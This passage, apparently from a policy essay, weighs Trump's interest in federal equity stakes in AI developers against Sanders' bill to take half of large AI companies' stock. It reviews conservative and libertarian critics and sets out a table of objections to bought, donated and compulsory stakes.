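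At least a dozen congressional Republican offices opposed the idea anyway, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. Senator Ted Cruz said the federal government shouldn't own shares in private companies. Stephen Moore, an outside adviser to the White House, called the plan the opposite of privatization. DeHaven is right that the party's leaders had been quiet about Intel, but many Republicans did speak up about AI.

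As of early December, the administration does not appear to have completed a deal for a stake in any AI developer. In early July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake, but described the discussions as very preliminary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* still called the stake "potential" on 13 July.

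### Whether Trump and Sanders want the same thing

DeHaven published his article on 2 June, three days before Trump's remarks. He argues that Republican criticism of Sanders will "ring hollow" because the party has already accepted federal ownership of private companies and now disputes only who gets to use that power. Democrats could cite Trump's stakes in chips, steel and minerals to justify owning part of any industry they consider too important to leave to the market, including housing and health care.

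This is a good argument against Republicans who defended the Intel deal. It doesn't apply to Cato or Rand Paul, who opposed both the deal and the bill, and inconsistent critics can still be right about the bill. DeHaven's headline also overstates Trump's role in opening the door, since Sanders was already trying to get stock for the government in 2022. Trump did make it harder for Republicans to object. Doug Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, had the same worry about the AI talks, and told NOTUS that they gave people like Sanders "some legitimacy".

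Other critics go further and treat the two men's policies as equivalent. The Washington Post editorial *Government ownership is a path to poverty* (3 June 2026) says that Trump calls his actions investments and Sanders calls his a tax, but that "the effect is the same". The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon.

Shareholders, however, lose nothing when the government pays full price for new stock, whereas under Sanders' bill they would lose half of every large AI company. The editors observed that Trump's stakes had not made investors fear for their property in general, but they would hardly have expected investors to stay as calm about Sanders' bill.

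Their better argument is that people don't need the government's help to gain from AI. Anyone can buy shares in Nvidia or Microsoft, and most Ford drivers benefit from their cars without owning Ford stock. This is true, but buying shares takes savings, and OpenAI's proposed public fund and Sanders' bill are both meant to reach people who have none.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute starts from Trump's remark that he and Sanders have some economic ideas that "aren't that far apart". It argues that a government with a share of the profits inevitably ends up directing the companies. "Inevitably" is too strong, because the corporate income tax gives the government a share of profits but no vote. The institute is especially annoyed with OpenAI for helping to design the arrangement, and finds it remarkable that politicians want to manage AI's wealth because there may be too much of it. But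 Sanders' complaint is that a few people will get most of the wealth, not that there will be too much.

Somin sees the likeness as an example of "horseshoe theory", the idea that the far left and far right resemble each other more than either resembles the center. He thinks socialists and nationalists both want the state to control major industries, with similarly bad results. But on The Volokh Conspiracy, he calls Trump's use of subsidies and regulatory pressure to acquire stakes "less obviously unconstitutional" than taking stock outright. According to a Cato Institute article of 10 June, Sanders' plan likewise has the clearest legal problems.

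### Sacks and the conservatives who see the appeal

David Sacks criticized Sanders' plan on 5 June, hours before Trump spoke favorably about public stakes. His post was more sympathetic than most attacks on the bill, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). Sacks opposed the government taking half of the companies but understood why the proposal resonated, even with conservatives. He blamed AI executives, who had advertised the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had begun to take back their predictions of massive job losses, but Sacks thought public trust was already damaged. He wrote that he "could almost support" the bill as a "stupidity tax".

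As a punishment, the tax would be badly aimed. Most of the loss would fall on shareholders who never predicted anything, including pension funds.

Sacks stopped short of supporting it because he feared government-run AI. Many conservatives worry that a central bank digital currency, electronic money issued by the state, would let officials monitor and block purchases. Sacks thought a central government AI would be worse because officials could use it to rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity, watch Americans on a massive scale and give benefits only to people who complied. He expected the government to use it against conservatives, and compared the result to China's social credit system.

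Gizmodo commented that Sacks might as well have been criticizing Trump. That is only partly fair, because Sacks was mainly worried about control, and a 5 percent stake without votes gives very little of it. But Sacks also said that government and the AI companies were already fusing, and blocking Sanders' bill wouldn't stop that. A government could use AI it bought to watch people or decide who gets benefits. Half the votes would matter if it wanted to change what the companies' chatbots tell everyone else, because it would need influence over the companies to do that.

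Other conservatives also found some merit in the idea. In PJ Media, Rick Moran rejected the bill but conceded that Sanders asks good questions. Senator Josh Hawley told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that he didn't want "big government owning Big Tech" and would rather break up the companies, but that he was more open to a sovereign wealth fund. Hawley's positions are compatible if the fund holds nonvoting shares, or if it invests money from a cash tax outside those companies.

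Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, was the clearest conservative supporter of a compulsory stake. Nolan reports that he argued for forcing AI companies to hand over 50 percent of their equity. She says this went further than Sanders, although Sanders' bill also calls for 50 percent.

### Buying, accepting and compelling

It can be hard to tell whether a deal counts as a purchase, as the Intel deal shows. GeekWire says Washington bought its Intel stake for cash, but Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that the administration has often taken stock in exchange for money that was originally meant to be provided without the government taking ownership.

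Suppose a company is worth $1,000, including a $100 grant that everybody expects it to receive. If officials then demand a tenth of the stock in exchange for the grant, the owners' remaining shares are worth $900. They have lost $100, as they would under a 10 percent version of Sanders' tax. But if nobody had expected the grant, the company would have been worth only $900 beforehand. The grant would raise its value to $1,000, and the owners' nine-tenths would still be worth $900. The government therefore either buys the stock at a fair price or gets it for nothing, depending on how likely the company was to receive the grant anyway.

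A donated stake also costs shareholders money. If a company worth $1,000 gives away 5 percent of its stock, someone who owns a tenth of the company loses $5, compared with $50 under the bill. The board chooses to donate, but an individual shareholder may hate the decision. She could at least vote against the directors or sue them for giving away company property, although they could reply that the political goodwill was worth as much as the stock.

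Government pressure can also make a donation less than voluntary. An administration that has already forced Anthropic to take a model offline doesn't need to threaten anyone openly. But AI companies may have their own reasons to offer shares. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit.

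Most objections to Sanders' bill apply to the other kinds of stake to some degree:

| Objection | 50 percent by law, without payment | 5 percent donated, without votes | Stake bought at market price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes property without compensation | Yes | Only if the company had no real choice | No |
| Reduces the value of existing owners' stock | By half | By 5 percent | No |
| Gives officials votes in the company | Half of them | No | Depends on the deal |
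| Gives the regulator a financial interest | Yes | Yes, but a tenth as large | Yes |
| Favors some companies over their rivals | Mainly covered companies over startups below the threshold | Yes, if only some donate | Yes |
| Puts taxpayers' money at risk | No | No | Yes |

Critics across the political spectrum share the objection that a stake would give the government a conflict of interest. DeHaven compares a government that owns part of the companies it regulates to a referee with a financial stake in the teams. Senator Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, asked whether Congress would pass a rule that hurt a company the government partly owned. The temptation to avoid such rules would grow with the size of the stake. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent would cost the government $6.25 billion if it owned 5 percent of the company, and $62.5 billion if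 it owned half.

Favoritism is a bigger problem for Trump's approach than for Sanders'. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, worried that the government would own part of one or two AI companies and then find that a rival had a better product. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, said companies already suspect the Defense Department favors firms it has invested in when it awards contracts. Sanders' bill largely avoids this problem among the biggest companies, because the government would own half of each one. But the government would still have a reason to protect them from startups too small to owe the tax.

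Trump's plan may also need authorization from Congress, which it doesn't have and which Sanders' bill would provide. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that the administration would probably need this authorization to hold donated shares, unless it put them in a separate government-affiliated body.
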